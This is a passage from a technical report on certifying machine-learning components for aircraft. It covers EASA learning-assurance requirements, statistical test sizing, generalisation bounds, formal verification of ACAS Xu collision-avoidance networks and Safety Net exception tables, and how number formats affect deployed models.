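| Training | Fits the weights to the training data | Learning curves, software and hardware versions, random seeds |
| Selection | Compares candidate models on the validation data | The candidates' scores and the reason for the choice |
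| Verification | Runs the chosen model on the test data | Results for each requirement, and who had access to the test data |
| Stability and robustness | Disturbs the training data and the inputs | Size of each disturbance and the change it caused |
| Freezing | Records the final model | A description complete enough to rebuild the model |

### From requirements to a chosen model

During planning, the applicant must explain how the loss function relates to the performance measures in the safety assessment. Training minimises only the loss, so if the loss treats a missed glider and a false alarm as equally bad, the network may accept more misses to avoid false alarms, even though misses are more dangerous. Setting acceptable values for the performance measures in advance stops the team from choosing values to fit the model's results.

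A model that is too simple for the task has high bias, meaning that it makes similar errors whatever data it trains on. One that is too complex can fit accidental details of its training data, so a different sample would produce a noticeably different model, a problem called high variance. To estimate bias and variance, EASA suggests methods such as training the model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. It allows a simpler model with more bias if it still meets its targets, because simpler models are easier to train and explain.

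EASA suggests measuring the final model's bias and variance as the mean and spread of its errors on the training data. These measurements are not enough by themselves, because a network that had memorised every training image would score zero on both. The memorisation could be detected only by testing the network on other data.

Durand and colleagues list what a team needs to repeat a training run: the data and labels, the architecture and its settings, the starting weights, the random seeds, the logs, and the exact hardware and software. They ran their training software in a deterministic mode and saved a snapshot of everything at each session. However, their network started from weights that others had trained on large public image collections. Repeating that earlier training would require the original data and very expensive computing.

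They also argue that certification needs only two of these items, the finished model and the test set, because an authority can rebuild the model from its description and check that it passes the tests, much as it would with hardware. EASA asks for more, including evidence that the training is reproducible and that every dataset can be traced to its source. The shorter list is not enough for demanding reliability targets, because tests alone cannot establish that the system meets them. The applicant then also needs the training records to support the claim.

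Durand and colleagues trained the network for up to 90,000 steps of four images each and kept the weights from around step 50,000, where the validation loss was lowest. By then the network had processed each training image about seven times on average. Using these earlier weights limits memorisation, and an auditor can see from the learning curves why the team chose them.

### One test on untouched data

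A model's validation score is usually slightly too high, because the team chose the model for scoring well on the validation set. Durand and colleagues therefore have a separate certification team keep the test set. The developers hand over a model and get back only the results, except that if the model fails, the certification team may also describe the general conditions in which it failed. It does not release the test images.

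Their test set has 3,488 real images from nine flights. The training set has 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones. EASA also prefers real test data, supplemented by synthetic data where real data are hard to collect, such as at the limits of the flight envelope.

Xwing, the company behind the detector, proposed to train on every runway where its aircraft would operate, which Durand and colleagues call "healthy" overfitting. They never split images from one landing between the training and test sets, but both sets can include the same runways. The test therefore measures performance on new landings at familiar runways. That suits an aircraft that uses only those runways, but the result would not apply to a new destination.

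Testing many models on the same test set also weakens the evidence. Suppose each of twenty unacceptable models has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Cima and colleagues allow evaluating several models on the test set only under careful control, because it can otherwise invalidate the performance guarantees. One simple control is to divide the permitted 5% among the models, which gives each of the twenty a limit of 0.25%.

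### Stability and robustness

A good average score does not show how a model reacts when conditions change slightly. EASA separates three properties that engineers often call robustness. A training method is stable if small changes to the data or the starting weights lead to similar models. A trained model is stable if ordinary disturbances within the ODD, such as sensor noise, change its output only a little. Robustness concerns harder cases: fog or snow at the edge of the ODD, inputs from outside it, and adversarial inputs designed to make the model fail.

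For a runway detector, a stability requirement might be that a 2% change in brightness moves no predicted corner by more than two pixels. Testers would apply the change to images from every part of the ODD and record the largest movement. They can also look for adversarial inputs with an optimisation program that adjusts an image until the network gives a wrong answer. EASA suggests adding such images to the training data to make the model more robust. A team that does this needs new images to test the improvement.

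The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) compares three groups of methods for checking these properties.

| Method | How it works | Best suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures performance on many varied inputs | Stability, bias and variance | Nobody can sample all possible inputs |
| Formal | Analyses the network mathematically for a whole set of inputs | Stability, and which outputs or states the system can reach | Usually covers only small regions around chosen inputs |
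| Empirical | Uses field trials, benchmarks and experts' judgement of outputs | Particular scenarios and less critical uses | Gives less confidence in the result |

The consortium tried these methods on public examples from space, cars and healthcare, and on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. It concluded that EASA's requirements for stability and robustness are workable and that a combination of methods gives the best coverage. But except in models with few inputs, most of the properties it could verify were local, meaning that they held near a particular input and not throughout the ODD.

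A robustness test that uses adversarial search may find a failure, but it doesn't estimate how often that failure would occur, which could be once in a million flights or never. Random testing gives an estimate of how often failures occur but may miss a rare and dangerous one.

### Generalisation bounds

EASA also asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model may perform in operation than in development. The bound guarantees that the difference in error stays within a tolerance ε, except with a small probability δ.

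The classical bounds come from the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who related the difference to the complexity of the family of models. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a flat page can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. For a VC dimension *d* and *N* independent training examples, EASA gives the bound:

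difference in error < √[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

If *d* is 10,000, *N* is 100,000 and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.55. For a model that gets 1% of the training examples wrong, this guarantees only that it will get fewer than 56% wrong in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. The VC dimension of a large image network can be far higher than 10,000.

The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model in the family, including those that memorise the data. It does not account for training's tendency to find models that work. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. Compressing the network can tighten the bounds, and future mathematics may also do so.

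Newer bounds have had mixed results. The MLEAP Consortium obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, including on aviation tasks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. It also warns that, for some measures based on the size of the weights, a network with a better value may generalise worse.

EASA's alternative is to calculate the bound from the test set. The team fixes the model before this test, so the bound has to hold only for that model and the formula doesn't include the network's complexity. This method requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

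### How many tests a claim needs

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a failure rate is below 10⁻³, an applicant needs 2,995 trials without a failure. The aircraft emergency braking system described earlier may miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, and showing that it meets this limit would take about 15,000 separate signs without a miss. Less demanding claims need fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates programs trained by trial and error, needs 45 failure-free trials to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

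A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Allowing one failure increases the number of trials required to 4,742, but the same system then passes 92% of the time. Allowing two failures increases it to about 6,300.

The team must fix the permitted number of failures before testing begins. If it adds trials after each failure until the result looks acceptable, the true confidence is lower than 95%. *CORE-RL* recommends adding tests only while success still looks feasible, which saves effort but requires a suitable formula. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses confidence limits that remain valid however often testers check the results, but these require a small multiple of the usual number of tests.

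Many papers on learned components use Hoeffding's inequality instead. For *n* independent tests, with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

For 10,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points, whatever the measured failure rate. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would require 1.5 million tests. If none of the 10,000 tests failed, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 0.03%, about forty times lower. Hoeffding's inequality is less precise because it applies to any measurement between 0 and 1 and does not account for the smaller random variation when failures are rare.

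The inequality is more useful when the permitted error rate is high, as it is for single images. Pai applies it to the sign detector, where the two-sided form requires 26,393 independent samples for a tolerance of 0.012 and a 0.1% chance of being wrong. At twelve images per sign, that is about 2,200 approaches, or many more once the team allows for the similarity between images of the same sign.

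### Butler and Finelli's argument

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies day and night would still take 342 years, and any significant change to the software would restart the count.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They found that extrapolating from the way failures become rarer as programmers correct mistakes also requires far too much testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs does not avoid the testing either. Two versions that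 each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together extremely rarely if their failures were independent, but experiments had found that separately written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take an impossible amount of testing.

Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional programs, but their arithmetic also applies to neural networks. An applicant with conventional software can rely on its development process instead of a measured failure rate. That process gives less assurance for a network, so the applicant depends more on tests. EASA initially excluded learned components from the two highest assurance levels, which is consistent with this.

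### Replies to the argument

One reply is that engineers usually have some evidence before testing begins. They may have experience with an earlier version, or strong reasons to trust the design. A simple Bayesian method counts this evidence as *m* failure-free trials, so that after *n* new trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/(*m* + *n*). If the evidence justifies *m* = 20,000, meeting a target of 10⁻⁴ takes about 10,000 new trials instead of 30,000.

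This works much less well at 10⁻⁹ per hour. A million hours of testing would supply only 0.03% of the three billion hours needed. Earlier evidence would have to make up for the rest, so the result would depend almost entirely on the engineers' initial opinion. Evidence about an earlier network also becomes less relevant after retraining, because the new weights may cause different errors.

Another reply is to concentrate tests where failures are likely. In importance sampling, testers deliberately choose difficult conditions more often than they occur in service and give each result less weight to compensate:

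estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) · Σ fail(*xᵢ*) · *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *P* is how often a condition occurs in operation, *Q* is how often the testers choose it, and fail(*xᵢ*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the earlier traffic example, 1% of encounters involved a dark aircraft against dark ground, and the camera system missed about 36% of those. In 1,000 random encounters, testers would expect ten such encounters and three or four misses. If half of the 1,000 encounters were dark on dark, they would expect about 179 misses, each weighted by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimate would still be 3.6 × 10⁻³, but much more precise.

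Durand and colleagues tested their runway detector in simulation with a related method, Bayesian safety validation. The method fits a quick-to-compute approximation of where the detector succeeds and fails, and uses it to choose the next conditions to test. For the demonstration they varied only the distance and the glide slope angle, and deliberately stopped after 33 iterations. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the target of 10⁻⁴. They suggested switching on the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target.

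Such methods reduce the number of tests but depend on the simulator and on a correct list of conditions. If the simulator never shows a wet runway facing a low sun, no method of choosing tests will find failures in those conditions. The 33 iterations are enough to locate a large region of failure on a two-dimensional map, but they would not establish that the detector fails less than once in 10,000 approaches unless the applicant could also justify the approximation between the tested points.

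Mathematical proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates the failure probability as *w* · *p*, where *w* is the share of operation that the proof does not cover and *p* is the failure probability within that share. If a proof covered all but one case in a thousand, a target of 10⁻⁹ would require *p* to be below 10⁻⁶. Showing this would take about three million tests of the remaining cases, instead of the three billion tests needed without the proof. If *w* were below 10⁻⁹, no tests would be necessary.

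The most practical response is to require less of the learned component. Demonstrating Xwing's target of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline flew more than 400 flights a week, so recording one approach per flight would take about 75 weeks, which is slow but possible. The nine flights in Xwing's test set are far too few, because even if the detector never failed on them, they would show only that it fails in fewer than 28% of approaches.

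None of these replies refutes Butler and Finelli for a component that must meet 10⁻⁹ by itself. If the component's target is less strict, the rest of the system must catch the remaining errors. But the replies make statistical evidence realistic for the less critical functions that authorities are willing to consider first.

### Tests that resemble operation

All these formulas assume that testers draw inputs independently and with the same frequencies as in operation. A test set that a company has collected over several years rarely meets this condition. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the ODD as a probability distribution, drawing test cases from it at random, and calculating in advance how many the team needs. Labelling so many cases takes a long time, so the paper recommends combining the method with simulation.

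Weighting the results, as described earlier, can partly correct an existing test set. Suppose 5,000 test encounters are in fog and 5,000 in clear air, but only 2% of real encounters are in fog. The system misses twenty aircraft in fog and none in clear air. The raw miss rate is 0.2%, while the weighted rate is 0.02 × 0.4%, or 0.008%. The weighted figure treats the miss rate in clear air as zero, but 5,000 clear encounters without a miss only show that it is below 0.06%. The applicant needs more tests in clear air to show that it is lower, even though every observed failure was in fog.

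The weighted figure also depends on the estimate of how often fog occurs. An applicant can compare the test conditions with independent records of weather, traffic and routes, and recalculate the figure for less favourable conditions. If a plausible increase in fog would take the system over its limit, the applicant should not rely on the weighted figure.

### A fatigue-life study

*A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez et al., 2025) applies many of these checks to a task outside the cockpit. Repeated loads gradually crack metal, and engineers normally need long simulations of airflow and structure to predict how many flights a part can make before a detectable crack forms. The study uses small neural networks to estimate this number from flight data such as speed, altitude and weight.

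A single network for the whole task learned poorly, so the team divided the task into steps. For flight, one network predicts the stresses at each place on the wing. Two more predict the damage from the large stress cycle between ground and air, and from gusts and manoeuvres. An ordinary formula then adds up the damage and calculates the life. Dividing the task also lets an engineer inspect the predicted stresses before relying on the final answer.

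The data cover 38 places on the wing of a military aircraft, seven kinds of mission and four values for how much holes and notches concentrate stress, which makes 1,064 combinations before filtering. For each place, the team used five missions for training, one for validation and one for testing. The errors are relative to the conventional calculation.

| Predicted quantity | Mean error | Median error | Largest error |
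|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the ground–air cycle | 8.1% | 3.7% | 81% |
| Damage from gusts and manoeuvres | 9.5% | 4.9% | 202% |
| Life, all test cases | 11.4% | 3.6% | 425% |
| Life between 1,000 and 1,000,000 flights | 4.0% | 2.9% | 17.7% |

The largest errors were for parts that would last more than a million flights, where accuracy matters little. For the shorter lives, Ladrón and colleagues used the validation data to set a margin of 13.5% on either side of a prediction. If the model predicts 10,000 flights, the expected range is 8,650 to 11,350. The margin covered 95.2% of the test cases, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for this share is 88% to 99%. Overestimating a part's life is the dangerous error, and Ladrón and colleagues suggest penalising it more heavily in future training.

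They also checked whether the test was too easy or too unlike the training data. Of 121 test cases, three were suspiciously close to training cases and had a mean error of 0.8%. Eight were isolated from the training data and had a mean error of 10.2%. An auditor can learn more from these two figures than from the overall average, because they show how much accuracy falls in less familiar conditions.

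The evidence is not enough to justify the word "certifiable" in the paper's title. The team chose the test mission separately for each place on the wing, and all seven missions appear in the test results. A mission that was new for one place had been in the training data for others, so the test does not show how well the model handles an entirely new mission. The answers treated as correct also came from the conventional calculation, not from observed cracks. EASA requires applicants who replace a detailed calculation with a learned one to document the accuracy of the original and any uncertainty that the replacement adds. The study provides useful evidence about the replacement, but an applicant would still have to show the accuracy of the original separately.

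### What explanation methods add

EASA asks applicants to identify who needs explanations of the model during development or after an incident, including engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The explanations should clarify how inputs relate to outputs and help to find remaining bias and unintended behaviour.

Some explanation methods describe the network as a whole, for example by generating the image that most strongly activates a particular node. Others explain a single answer. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affected the answer. One way to make one is to cover each small area of the image in turn and measure how much the network's score changes.

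Such a map could expose the dependence on tyre marks described earlier, which engineers might not notice from the average score. If a runway detector's score falls sharply when they cover the marks, they can check whether it depends on them by testing it on runways without tyre marks. They can then measure the failure rate and add suitable training images.

A reassuring map is much weaker evidence. It may highlight the runway in a hundred images while the network depends on something else in the next one. It also shows where the network is sensitive, but not whether its answer is reliable. Durand and colleagues therefore leave explanation methods out of their certification argument and use them only for development and for investigating failures. EASA still expects them, because its other learning objectives may not make the inner workings of a complex network clear enough. However, it describes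 the available methods as illustrative and says the subject needs further research. For now, an auditor can reasonably ask what problems the team found by using the explanations and what it did about them, but should not accept the explanations in place of test results.

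## Proving properties of the model and preserving them on the aircraft computer

Statistical tests estimate how often a model is wrong, whereas a mathematical proof can establish that the model never breaks a stated rule within a region of inputs, including inputs that nobody tested. Much of the research on such proofs uses aircraft collision avoidance, where a table already lists the right answers. A proven property must also hold for the program on the aircraft, which runs on different hardware from the computer that trained the model and often uses different arithmetic.

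### A decision table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to succeed TCAS II, the system on today's airliners. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also order turns. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of steps with uncertain outcomes. In advance, a computer calculates the expected penalty for each possible instruction, counting both collisions and needless manoeuvres. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and chooses the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

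Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe the tables for turns. Each entry combines one of 41 distances to the other aircraft, 39 bearings, 39 relative headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 times until the two lose vertical separation:

41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 89,799,840 entries

There are five such tables, one for each instruction the system may have given last: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each takes up 944 MB. By comparison, one current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

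Researchers therefore proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes, which gives 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes per number, one network needs about 53 kB and all 45 need about 2.4 MB. For experiments, researchers use HCAS and VCAS, which are simpler, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

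### What a proof about a network states

A proof about a network shows that every input in a given region produces an output that meets a given condition. In an example from Boniol and colleagues, the network must output "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is directly behind the aircraft, between 8,500 and 62,000 feet away, on nearly the same heading and no faster than the aircraft ahead. Infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed fit this description, so tests can only sample them.

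A tiny network is enough to show how the proofs work. It has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two hidden nodes:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)  *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)  *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A constraint solver searches for a counterexample, a permitted value of *x* that makes *y* greater than 1.5. Each node is either on (above zero) or off, so there are four cases. In each case, *y* is a linear function of *x*.

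| Nodes that are on | What this implies | Output | Can *y* exceed 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ only | *x* is positive | *y* = *x* | No, it is at most 1 |
| *h*₂ only | *x* is negative | *y* = −*x* | No, it is at most 1 |
| Neither | *x* is zero | *y* = 0 | No |
| Both | *x* is both positive and negative | None | No, this case is impossible |

No case contains a counterexample, which proves the property. If the limit were 0.9, the solver would find a counterexample in the first row, such as *x* = 0.95, and engineers could confirm it by running the network.

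Reachability analysis works forwards from the inputs. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, each hidden node lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range includes every possible output, but it is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5 because it allows both nodes to equal 1 at once. Splitting the input range solves this. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is zero and *y* is at most 1. The same bound holds when *x* is between −1 and 0, which completes the proof.

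More elaborate methods follow the same principles. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) applies reachability analysis to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using star sets, which are shapes that describe the possible outputs more tightly than simple ranges. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) goes one by one through the regions where a network is linear and solves a linear optimisation problem in each.

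Checking every case is difficult because the number of cases doubles with every node and can reach 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Practical tools first find the nodes that are always on or always off in the region of interest, then split only the remaining nodes into cases.

### From Reluplex to current tools

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first constraint solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks. Its developers used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Some checks took seconds, others days, and a few never finished. By 2023, the organisers of an annual competition for such tools allowed only 116 seconds per check on the same networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists 186 checks, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each.

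The leading tools now handle much larger and more varied networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN first. α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor to calculate bounds for every node, and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. It accepts image networks and transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, as well as small networks like those for ACAS Xu. The competition's new format for stating properties allows conditions that link several inputs, such as "the intruder is no faster than the aircraft ahead".

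An applicant still cannot count on an answer, because a tool may run out of time on a large network or a wide region. A tool can also give a wrong answer. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check.

Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods treat numbers as exact while a computer rounds them at every step. In 2026, the competition organisers gave full points for a counterexample that missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001, but only an exact counterexample could overturn another tool's claim to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on inputs very close to a boundary can still depend on how the computer executes the network. An applicant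 can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property than the aircraft needs, with a margin larger than the rounding error.

### Comparing a network with the whole table

A network can satisfy all ten properties and still issue the wrong turn command in a situation that none of them covers. Average accuracy can also hide such errors. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the original networks with the tables and found that they matched 92% to 99% of the entries that require no manoeuvre, but only 57% to 70% of those that do. If 90% of entries required no manoeuvre, a network that matched 98% of those and 60% of the rest would match about 94% overall.

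A Safety Net removes these errors by combining the network with a small table of exceptions.

1. Engineers train the network on the entire original table. They keep no separate test data, because the aim is to memorise the table and not to predict unseen cases.
2. They run the network on every entry and compare its instruction with the table's.
3. They store each entry where the two disagree, together with the correct instruction.
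4. In flight, the system looks in the exception table first. If the current situation is there, it uses the stored instruction. Otherwise it runs the network.

A poor network does not make the result less accurate. It only makes the exception table longer.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues built an early version for part of ACAS Xu. They fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no time left before the loss of vertical separation. They divided this space into 304,000 boxes, whose edges were neighbouring values in the table. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could give only instructions that the table also gives there. A fast reachability tool took about 15 minutes to settle the easy boxes, and two constraint solvers, one of them Reluplex, needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest. They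 put the boxes without a proof into the exception table.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, published a broader study of HCAS and VCAS. They checked individual table entries and not the space between them.

| | ACAS Xu, 2021 | HCAS, 2026 | VCAS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units checked | 304,000 boxes | 2,151,680 entries | 36,481,185 entries |
| Network agreement with the table | About 95% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
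| Size of the networks | 122 to 218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception table | Under 0.2 MB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The DLR team varied the number of layers, the number of nodes per layer, the node function and the output format, and trained every combination five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes worked best. ReLU, the simplest of the three node functions, generally gave the shortest exception tables. Training a network only to pick the best instruction, rather than to reproduce the cost of each one, reduced the typical number of exceptions at least tenfold. The team suspects that HCAS networks handle angles poorly because −180° and 180° are the same direction but are opposite extremes numerically. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine should help.

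The 2021 sizes in the table seem too large for the networks' design, since 45 networks with 50 nodes per layer should need only a few megabytes. The sizes may include more than the weights, or the weights may be stored in a very inefficient format.

Christensen and colleagues report that their Safety Nets use less memory than the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, by a factor of almost a thousand for HCAS and slightly more than ten for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. An ordinary table storing the best instruction for each entry in one byte would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. They estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would cut the VCAS total from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB. They also warn that a full ACAS X would have far more entries, so these sizes do not predict what a real product would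 need. The study therefore shows that a Safety Net can match a table exactly, but not yet that it saves memory.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, an alternative to networks that finds each instruction through a series of yes-or-no questions and stores each repeated pattern only once. The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and give the same instruction as the original table for every entry. However, they do not store the costs, which ACAS Xu combines to choose an instruction when several aircraft are nearby. Networks trained only to pick the best instruction seem to have the same limitation. If an applicant needs only the instruction for one intruder, the exact diagram is easier to justify than a network with an exception table.

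### Between the entries, and errors in the table

Christensen and colleagues argue that the generalisation bound EASA asks for is zero for a Safety Net, because they have checked every entry. That is true for the entries, but the distance from one real aircraft to another almost always falls between entries, such as those for 3,000 and 4,000 feet.

Their system rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the table. They say the original implementations interpolate, estimating costs between neighbouring entries. The two methods can give different instructions, as in this invented example.

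| Distance | Cost of "clear of conflict" | Cost of "turn left" | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 feet | 10 | 6 | Turn left |
| 4,000 feet | 4 | 5 | Clear of conflict |
| 3,600 feet, interpolated | 6.4 | 5.4 | Turn left |
| 3,600 feet, rounded to 4,000 | 4 | 5 | Clear of conflict |

Between 3,500 and 3,800 feet, the interpolated table gives a turn command while the rounded one does not, although they agree at both entries. Boniol and colleagues describe the operational tables as using the nearest entry, so the two accounts of ACAS Xu conflict. An applicant would have to determine which behaviour the standard requires before claiming a replacement is equivalent.

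The 2021 method covers the space between entries, but if the corners of a box have different instructions, it accepts any of them anywhere in the box. It therefore rules out instructions that appear at none of the corners, but does not specify exactly where one instruction should change to another.

The tables may also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties against the tables and found that four fail in at least one table. They confirmed each failure by looking up the entry concerned. Two of the four are among properties five to ten, which researchers originally checked on only one network each, so those two failures do not necessarily contradict the earlier proofs. But a perfect copy of the tables would break some rules that researchers had considered desirable. Either those rules do not apply in every situation, or the tables sometimes give bad instructions.

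Only people who understand the operation can decide which. The tables are the best answers for a particular model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and real encounters may differ from that model. Damour and colleagues therefore also simulated encounters to compare how the aircraft behaved under the original tables and under the replacement.

### Why this does not work for camera images

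Nobody could list every possible camera image in a table. Faster computers would not help, because no rule gives the correct answer for each image. People can mark the runway in a photograph, but this gives the answer only for that photograph.

Engineers can still prove local properties. For instance, a tool might show that the predicted runway corners move by less than two pixels if no pixel in a given photograph changes by more than one intensity level. This covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person, and the proof does not cover the same runway in fog or from another angle. It also does not show that the original prediction was correct, since a tool could equally prove that a network misses the runway in all of these images.

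Some models with only a few inputs also lack a full specification. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Helicopters have no sensor for this, so operators currently add up cautious estimates for the crew, fuel and load. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warnings and maintenance planning. The network uses 25 successive readings of 14 quantities, such as speed, altitude and engine power.

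No simple formula connects these readings to the weight, so the team at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA could not specify the right output for each input. It instead required the average error to stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and measured 1.9% on test data. The team used reachability analysis to prove a narrower property, that no intermediate result would grow too large for the computer's number format as long as the readings stayed within their permitted ranges. To make this proof possible, it had replaced some functions inside the network with ones that limit their output to between 0 and 1. A model changed in this way may need more training to meet its accuracy requirement.

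### What must stay the same on the flight computer

In the second V of the W-shaped process, engineers export the trained model to a neutral description, often in the ONNX format, and then convert it into code for the flight computer. Semantics preservation means that the deployed model behaves as the trained one did, so the evidence gathered during training and testing remains valid.

How closely the two models match depends on how much detail the description specifies. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels, each including the previous ones.

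| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical operations | Number format and rounding |
| 1 | The number format, such as 32-bit floating point | The order of calculations |
| 2 | The order of every addition and multiplication | How the processor carries them out |
| 3 | The processor's instructions and rounding rules | Nothing, so the outputs are identical |

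ONNX specifies the mathematics and the number formats but does not fully define what happens when a result is too large for its format. A working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-critical systems.

### Why the order of addition matters

In ordinary arithmetic, the order in which numbers are added makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic it can, because the computer rounds after each step. The common 16-bit format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 should give 2,049, but the computer rounds this back to 2,048. Suppose a node adds 2,048, 1 and −2,048:

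(2,048 + 1) − 2,048 = 2,048 − 2,048 = 0

(2,048 − 2,048) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

If this sum is the score for "turn left" and "clear of conflict" scores 0.5, a system that chooses the higher score will turn the aircraft or not depending on the order of addition. The 32-bit format has the same problem, but only with much larger numbers, such as 16,777,216 instead of 2,048. In practice, the differences are usually tiny and matter most when two instructions have nearly equal scores.

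In Safety Nets, engineers build the exception table from the network's answers on a workstation. If the flight computer rounds differently, the network may give a wrong instruction for an entry missing from the exception table. The safest solution is to repeat the full comparison on the flight computer. On Christensen and colleagues' workstation, VCAS takes about 46 microseconds per answer, so checking all 36 million entries one by one would take less than half an hour. A computer a hundred times slower would take about two days.

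### A budget for small differences

Where nobody can check every input, engineers can allow for a small difference between the two models:

error of the deployed model ≤ error of the trained model + difference between the two models

In Valot and colleagues' 2025 study, an earlier version of the weight estimator had an average error of 0.053 on its output scale, and the limit was 0.07. The deployed model could therefore differ from the trained one by up to 0.017 and still meet that limit. The team repeated this calculation for its other performance measures and used the smallest result, 0.008, as the maximum difference allowed between the two models.

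They then ran the model in several number formats on 4,288 samples.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, standard | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, bfloat16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
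| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Quantisation converts a model to a less precise format. If weights range from −1 to 1, an 8-bit integer format can divide that range into steps of 1/127. A weight of 0.0317 then becomes 4/127, or about 0.0315, and takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number. How a format allocates its bits also matters. Of the two 16-bit floating-point formats in the table, bfloat16 keeps only 8 significant bits, compared with 11 for the standard one, and it failed.

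With this method, engineers can check the deployed model without knowing the helicopters' correct weights, because they only compare it with the trained model. But the table lists the largest differences that occurred in the samples, and another input could produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work should prove a limit on the difference for all inputs. They think EASA's objective for this step may not be enough, because it refers only to the test data.

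### Exact copies

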